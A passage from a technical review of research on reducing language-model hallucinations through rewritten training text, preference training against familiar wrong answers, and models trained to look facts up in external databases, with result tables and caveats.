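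The rewriting can also introduce hallucinations. When someone asks GPT-4 how two entities are related, it may invent a relation that the document does not contain, and the smaller model will train on it as fact. Yang and colleagues read a few of the books, checked a sample of the generated text about them and found no errors. They warn that material such as a difficult research paper could be riskier. A sample from a few books is weak evidence that all 455 million generated tokens are accurate. An invented relation may also do more damage than an ordinary mistake if several generated passages repeat it.

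### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph treats every document the same way. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) first asked a model to suggest ways of studying each document, such as making a timeline of a historical period, comparing the material with something familiar or writing quiz questions. The model then carried out each suggestion and was trained on the results. In one version, the prompt also described the kind of test the model would face, but didn't include the actual questions.

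They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words for each method. The first test, SimpleWikiQA, has 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The second test uses company financial reports, and its column below covers questions that mostly require finding a stated fact. Both columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|
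| No extra training | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| No extra training, document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the best version did as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the right document. Lin and colleagues left EntiGraph out because Yang and colleagues had found it did worse than questions and answers.

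The researchers checked 100 test questions and found that the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of them than Active Reading did, yet taught the model less. Active Reading's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from mentioning more of the tested facts. They think variety made the difference, since texts from Active Reading had fewer phrases in common with one another. This evidence is only a correlation, but it agrees with the experiment on biographies, where Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text deliberately.

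The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on text it had generated itself, and slightly lower, 62.3%, when a 70-billion-parameter model generated the text instead. If mistakes in the generated text had been the main limit on learning, text from the stronger model should have raised the score.

Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all 6 million articles of Wikipedia, which produced a trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of SimpleQA correctly, up from 7.3% for the Llama model it started from. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%. The gains on more ordinary questions were small: from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA and from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions.

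WikiExpert still failed on more than three quarters of SimpleQA questions. Lin and colleagues do not report how many of the failures were false answers rather than refusals, so it is unclear how much hallucinations fell, if at all. If both models always answered, the share of false answers fell from about 93% to 77%.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

Finetuning a trained model on new facts may itself cause hallucinations. Zorik Gekhman and others linked the two in a 2024 study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Lin and colleagues cite it as one reason to think finetuning is an unreliable way to add facts. A plausible explanation is that a model finetuned to give answers it does not know learns not only those answers but also a general habit of giving the right kind of answer, whether or not its weights contain the fact.

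Training on new facts can also make a model forget old ones. Zucchet and colleagues finetuned a model on new people and found that it forgot more about the original people as they added more new ones. Finetuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this forgetting, so the new facts caused it, not finetuning in general. The researchers reproduced the effect in a very simple network without attention, which supports their view that new facts overwrite old ones in the layers that store them.

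Lin and colleagues had a related problem when they added more Wikipedia articles to the training text. With 4 or 16 times as many articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially, although the larger set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. They fixed this by mixing in much more ordinary text and raising the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, from 0.00001 to 0.0003. They do not know why the ordinary text restored the model's accuracy on the obscure questions even though the number of training steps on the relevant articles stayed the same.

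Before this recovery, the model's wrong answers were fluent and plausible. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who won in a different year and appears in the same article. If the causal claim is right, we would expect this kind of mistake, where the model gives a name that occurs near the award instead of the correct one. But one example cannot show how common such mistakes were.

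### Making familiar wrong answers less likely

If familiar wrong answers displace rare correct ones, making the wrong ones less likely should help. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PretrainRL*. In their example, a training collection mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones. A model can predict most of that text well by learning that shoes are red, whatever the brand. It will then wrongly predict that Brand B's shoes are red.

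To find such answers, the researchers had each model list its likeliest answers to many questions of the same kind and collected the 20 most frequent. They then paired the correct answer to each question with five wrong ones from the list and trained the model to prefer the correct one. For each pair, the error is

−log σ( *β* log [*p*(true) / *p*₀(true)] − *β* log [*p*(false) / *p*₀(false)] )

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* was 0.1. The error starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.63 if the true answer becomes twice as likely and the false one half as likely, but it falls just as far if the false answer becomes a quarter as likely and the true one stays the same. A model can therefore reduce the error without learning the fact, so Liu and colleagues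 added ordinary next-word training on the correct answers.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects.

| Model | Before | Preference pairs only | Correct answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.1 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 50.2 |

In the Qwen models, adding the pairs raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points over training on correct answers alone. This is some evidence that familiar wrong answers compete with correct ones. A comparison with unfamiliar wrong answers would show whether familiarity matters or any contrast would work as well. The Llama result is harder to interpret, because training on the correct answers should not have made that model worse. All the models used the same settings, which may not have suited Llama.

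The scores also seem to measure memorisation of the test, because Liu and colleagues trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions, repeated three times, and describe no separate questions for testing. They do show that the models kept most of their other abilities. Qwen3 4B's score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed, though it lost almost six points on reasoning problems.

Liu and colleagues measure hallucination by accuracy and reject training models to say "I don't know", which they think only hides the problem. Even after the full treatment, Qwen3 4B failed to answer 62% of the questions correctly. Declining to answer those questions would have avoided any false answers among them.

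### Finding and repairing gaps

Jiang and colleagues test the model first and choose the new training text according to what it gets wrong, whereas the methods described so far decide in advance how to rewrite a text. Their method builds a knowledge graph from a set of documents and divides it into small pieces, mostly single relations and chains of relations. For each piece, it tests whether the model can recognise the fact in a list, recall it, understand it, reason from it and apply it. It then generates training text to address the model's main weakness, retrains the model and tests it again.

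The same failure can have different causes. When the Qwen model could not recall a fact, it still recognised the fact in a list 38% of the time. When it failed to apply a piece of knowledge, it could recall all the associated facts tested in 13% of cases and could neither recall nor recognise any of them in 29%. Adding more statements of those facts to the training text might help when the model can neither recall nor recognise them, but would probably not help when it can already recall them all.

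On the company's safety rules, the model's score rose from 17.4 to 31.5, 51.0 and then 58.9 over three rounds. The best competing method, which generates questions and answers, reached 28.0. On the general questions, the lead was smaller, 32.7 to 26.8. The researchers wrote the safety test themselves, though they tried to keep its questions from overlapping with the training material.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the kind of text rather than the repeated testing. Training once on all the generated material, with no selection, already gave a score of 50.5. Training only on exercises in understanding or applying the rules gave 48.0, compared with 23.2 for exercises in recognising and recalling them. The safety test has more questions about using the rules than about reciting them, which favours the exercises in understanding and applying. Still, the gap fits Zhang and colleagues'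 finding that models learn a fact in a more usable form when the training text makes them use it.

Jiang and colleagues score the quality of answers but do not count false statements separately. After the last round, the model scored 69 on applying the rules but only 39 on recalling the facts in them. The scores do not show whether the remaining failures of recall were blank answers or confident inventions, a difference that would matter to an employee asking about a safety rule.

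## Does keeping facts in a database help?

Even if developers rewrite the training text, the model still has to store each fact in its weights and recall it later. Other remedies avoid both steps by marking the relations in the training text, storing the facts in a database outside the model, and training the model to look them up. Anyone can then correct a wrong fact by editing one entry.

### One sentence in training and in use

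The limited memory language model, or LMLM, is the work of Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. The group first called it a "large memory" model, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025). They prepare the training text in four steps:

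1. GPT-4o marks the facts in a small set of documents. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value, so it is a fact triple under slightly different names.
2. A second model scores these annotations, and the researchers discard the tenth that it finds most surprising. Many of these are badly formatted, too specific or impossible to anticipate from the preceding text.
3. The researchers train an annotator on the rest. This is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and it marks the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
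4. The marked facts go into a database, which ends up with 54.6 million triples.

In the researchers' example, "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes a longer sentence with a lookup in the middle. The table shows its parts in order.

| Part of the sentence | Counts towards the training error? | Where it comes from in use |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Yes | Model |
| A marker that starts a lookup | Yes | Model |
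| Napoleon, birth date | Yes | Model |
| August 15, 1769 | No | Database |
| August 15, 1769 (the original words) | Yes | Model, by copying |

The training error is the usual one with a switch added:

error = −Σ *m* log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

Here *m* is 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else, so training does not reward the model for predicting the date from memory. The date does count when it appears again, but by then the model only has to copy it from earlier in the text.

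A lookup is also easier to learn than a date, because a model can use the same kind of query after "was born on" for everyone, but has to learn each person's birth date separately. Suppose an ordinary model gives Napoleon's birth date a probability of 0.001, for an error of 6.9. A model with lookups might give the right query a probability of 0.4 and then copy the date with a probability of 0.9, for a total error of about 1.0.

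When the finished model writes about Napoleon, it produces the lookup marker and the query, and a separate program searches the database. The program compares vectors for the query and the stored entries, so a query for "birthday" can also find an entry for "birth date". If no entry is similar enough, the program returns "unknown". The model then continues its sentence.

### Results against models of the same size

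Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch on the same Wikipedia text, with an ordinary version and a version with lookups at each size. Each cell of the table lists the ordinary model's result first.

| Model | Perplexity | Supported claims in biographies (%) | T-REx (%) | PopQA, rare subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 14.1 → 11.8 | 10.7 → 20.6 | 41.2 → 54.6 | 18.5 → 49.9 |
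| Llama 2 design, 176M | 8.5 → 6.7 | 10.1 → 30.6 | 46.3 → 54.1 | 24.6 → 49.6 |
| GPT-2 design, 355M | 12.2 → 9.9 | 14.4 → 23.9 | 44.9 → 58.7 | 21.4 → 52.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 382M | 7.7 → 6.3 | 14.0 → 31.9 | 52.0 → 58.1 | 22.7 → 50.8 |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average error per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 7.7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.7 equally likely tokens. The perplexities for models with lookups are slightly too low, because the researchers fixed where each lookup occurred, which reveals to the model that a fact is coming.

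The biography score, called FActScore, is close to a direct measure of hallucination. A program splits each biography into single claims and checks how many a trusted source supports. The 382-million-parameter model with lookups scored close to Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters and scored 34.0. But the source didn't support about two thirds of the smaller model's claims.

The researchers also helped the models use the database by raising the probability of the lookup markers in biographies and forcing a lookup at each blank in T-REx, a test of completing factual sentences. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models would do without this help. The two versions did about equally well on five tests of general language understanding.

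### Deleting a fact

It is hard to remove a fact from a model's weights without damaging others. To test whether a database makes this easier, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to look up the answers in a database, then deleted the entries for 5% of the questions.

The aim is a model that a statistical test cannot distinguish from one that never had those facts. The model with lookups passed this test, and its other abilities did not get worse. A leading method for training ordinary models to forget made one of the same size worse at other questions.

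This is an easy case because the authors are fictitious, so the model could not have learned about them anywhere else. Deleting Napoleon's entry from the database would not remove what a model had learned about him in ordinary pretraining. Even the models trained from scratch with lookups kept some knowledge in their weights. With the database switched off, the 382-million-parameter model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences correctly, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. However, some of the answers are easy to guess from the surrounding words.

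### Facts without relation labels

The original LMLM's annotator created its own relation labels instead of choosing from a fixed list, and the database ended up with 8.5 million labels, about one for every six facts. To look up a fact, the model had to write a label similar to the stored one. Any fact that did not fit a triple stayed out of the database.

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removed both requirements. In it, a fact is any short stretch of text that answers a question. For example, an annotator marks "August 15, 1769" and pairs it with the question "When was Napoleon born?" The model sees these questions only in training. In use, it writes a single marker, and its internal state at that point is the database query. The database pairs the model's internal state at each marked fact in Wikipedia with the text of that fact.

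For this to work, the state before a fact has to resemble the state after the matching question. Training therefore adds a second error. If *f* is the vector before a fact, *q* is the vector for its question and *q*ₖ stands for each question in the same batch of training text, half of this error is the average of

−log [ exp(*f*·*q* / 0.07) / Σ exp(*f*·*q*ₖ / 0.07) ]

The other half does the same in reverse, starting from the question. Suppose there are two questions, and *f*·*q* is 0.8 for the right one and 0.5 for the wrong one. Dividing the difference by 0.07 and exponentiating gives odds of about 73 to 1 for the right question, so the error is 0.014. If both products were 0.8, the error would be 0.69, and training would lower *f*·*q* for the wrong question.

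The researchers rebuilt the original LMLM with better annotations and trained it the same way as their own model. The table gives results for models with 360 million parameters.

| Model | Training text | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wikipedia | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| LMLM | Wikipedia | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
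| Co-LMLM | Wikipedia | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary | Web and Wikipedia | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM | Web and Wikipedia | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

Co-LMLM had a lower perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia than the ordinary Wikipedia-trained model (10.5 versus 14.0), and it also passed the deletion test. Feldman and colleagues point out that it scored higher on SimpleQA than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. This comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves, because that version of SimpleQA is meant to measure knowledge stored in a model's parameters, and Co-LMLM could consult a database of 240 million facts.

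They also trained a version that writes out its question in words before each lookup. It scored 15.4 on TriviaQA and 7.5 on SimpleQA, while the Co-LMLM trained on the same text scored 36.9 and 21.7. A short question leaves out most of the information that an internal state can carry from the preceding passage.

Co-LMLM's database has no relation labels, yet it reduced false claims more than a database of labelled triples did, which complicates the remedy claim. The training questions do specify the relations, so explicit relations may still matter for teaching a model what to look up, though they seem to matter less for storing the answers.

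### Starting from an existing database

A hospital or a company may already have a database that it trusts. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, June 2026) starts from such a database and trains an existing model to use it. The main test uses 99 relations from YAGO, a general knowledge graph with 109 million facts.

The researchers first choose facts so that every relation appears between 1,000 and 2,000 times, however rare it is in YAGO. GPT-5 mini turns these facts into about 37,000 short encyclopedia-style paragraphs with lookups in them. The researchers finetune Qwen3 models on the paragraphs, again leaving the returned values out of the error. Each relation has its own token, so a model cannot look up a relation that does not exist. In a tenth of the lookups, they replace the answer with a failure signal to teach the model to continue from its own knowledge.

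The table compares KARLA with the same Qwen3 models answering from memory, and with those models given all of YAGO's facts about the subject in the prompt. Scores are percentages.

| Model size | PopQA: memory | PopQA: facts in prompt | PopQA: KARLA | Biographies: memory | Biographies: facts in prompt | Biographies: KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.4 | 54.5 | 78.6 | 22.8 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
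| 1.7B | 22.3 | 55.0 | 79.0 | 23.7 | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| 4B | 23.4 | 56.2 | 80.9 | 24.2 | 56.8 | 58.9 |
| 8B | 27.3 | 58.7 | 80.6 | 26.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |

With KARLA, the smallest model was far more accurate than the largest one without database lookups. The PopQA scores are not comparable with those of the LMLMs, because the researchers replaced ambiguous names in the questions with Wikipedia titles. Perplexity was also 16% lower on average than in models finetuned on the same paragraphs without lookups.

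Crespin and colleagues report that KARLA beats putting the facts in the prompt on both tests, but for biographies this is true only of the 4-billion-parameter model. KARLA's biographies contain more claims. The smallest model averaged about 41 claims per biography with KARLA, of which roughly 19 lacked support, and 31 with the facts in the prompt, of which about 15 lacked support. KARLA therefore produced more supported claims but also more unsupported ones. Working from memory, the same model made about 31 unsupported claims per biography.

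Much of the gain depends on a short description of the subject, which KARLA adds to the prompt. Without it, the smallest model's biography score fell to 24.5, hardly better than when it answered from memory. The score was just as low when the description was present but every lookup failed, so the description did not simply supply the answers. It seems to help the model work out what to look up.

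KARLA's fixed list has a drawback too, because adding a relation requires more training. KBLaM, an earlier system, turns the facts in a database into vectors that the model's attention can read directly, so it needs no queries. But the model has to attend to the whole database each time, which Crespin and colleagues say limits KBLaM to small databases.

### Graphs built from documents

The usual way to give a chatbot outside facts is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model. GraphRAG first builds a graph of entities and relations from the documents, then retrieves from that graph.

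*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) compares seven GraphRAG systems, which give the model explicit relations, with ordinary RAG, which gives it plain text. On simple factual questions, ordinary RAG did as well or better, although GraphRAG should have a clear advantage if explicit relations were what models lacked. The researchers suggest that processing the graph can add redundant or irrelevant information to the prompt. These questions do not require a model to connect several ideas, so a graph has the least to offer on them. On creative writing tasks about novels, one graph system was the most faithful to its sources, while ordinary RAG covered more of the evidence.

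Claims that GraphRAG produces better summaries need some caution, because *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) reports that a language model's judgment of two summaries depends strongly on the order in which they appear.

Ordinary RAG also competes well with models trained to look facts up. When Feldman and colleagues gave their ordinary web-trained model four Wikipedia passages with each question, it beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5% to 36.9%) and T-REx (86.4% to 54.5%), but did worse on PopQA (33.9% to 50.6%) and SimpleQA (15.3% to 21.7%). Combining the two methods gave the best results on PopQA and SimpleQA.

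A model may ignore facts put in its prompt. Crespin and colleagues tested this by replacing the facts of 400 entities in YAGO with those of another entity of the same kind, so that Paris might get London's population and area. KARLA, with 4 billion parameters, gave the altered answer to 96.1% of the questions. The same Qwen3 model with the altered facts in its prompt did so for 87.3%, and for only 77.8% when the subject was among the most popular. Some of its errors were the real answers it had learned in training. Knowing a fact well made the model less likely to follow its prompt, which is nearly the opposite of failing to learn relations.

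### Where lookups go wrong

Some errors enter the database before the model uses it. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles, and examined several of the articles themselves. The annotators had missed only 19 of 723 facts, but just 76% of the annotations were correct in every respect. Some of the others marked something that was not a fact, and some paired a fact with the wrong question. An annotator that writes out triples can also invent an answer, which Co-LMLM's annotators cannot do because Co-LMLM stores the exact words of the source.

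Wrong queries seem to cause more errors. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, Co-LMLM got 45 wrong. In 32 of these cases it looked something up but did not get the right answer, in 12 it never queried the relevant fact, and in one it retrieved the right answer but did not use it. When asked who wrote *Rage*, it found Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, it found a cinematographer and then a photography magazine. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 of the 1,399 PopQA answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

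A query can also return the wrong kind of fact. In a sample biography from the 2025 version of LMLM, the model queried the database for the year the footballer Ko Itakura joined a club, and the database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. The model still gave a year, 2013. The ordinary model of the same size did worse, describing Itakura as an album by a Japanese singer.

Missing entries should be the easiest problem to handle, because a failed lookup clearly shows that the system lacks a fact. The relation learner in the toy corpus had the same kind of detectable gap. A system could respond by declining to answer, but KARLA and Co-LMLM fall back on the model's weights, and LMLM inserts "unknown" and continues. Falling back on the weights may produce a correct answer, but it also brings back the risk of hallucination that the database was meant to remove. KARLA at least makes it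 possible to tell which parts of an answer came from the database.

Many facts, such as the reason for Napoleon's exile to Elba, do not fit neatly into a triple. Co-LMLM can store a phrase that gives a reason, though its tests mostly cover names, dates and places. KARLA makes one lookup at a time and picks an answer at random when a relation has several. This works for a sentence that mentions one of a singer's awards, but not for a question about all of them. Crespin and colleagues leave questions that combine several lookups to future work.

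### Learning what to ask

These systems support the remedy claim in a broad sense. Models that could look facts up made fewer false claims than models of the same size that had to remember them. But this result does not support the learning claim, because the training was designed to stop the models from memorising the facts.

The experiments are also not a clean test of the remedy claim, because they both spell out the relations in the text and give the model a database. With the database switched off, two of the four sizes of LMLM did slightly better on biographies than ordinary models and two did worse, so the marked text brought no consistent benefit on its own. Co-LMLM, however, scored 18.7 on biographies with 360 million parameters and no database, compared with 10.0 for the ordinary model, perhaps because it made fewer specific claims.

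A model that looks up facts still has to learn something about relations. To look up Napoleon's birth date, it has to recognise which person and which relation the sentence is about. On paragraphs about subjects outside its training text, KARLA identified the right subject at least 99% of the time and the right relation 87% to 91% of the time. This is some evidence that even small models can distinguish relations, though word patterns may be enough to do this in many cases, since "was born on" nearly always precedes a date of birth.
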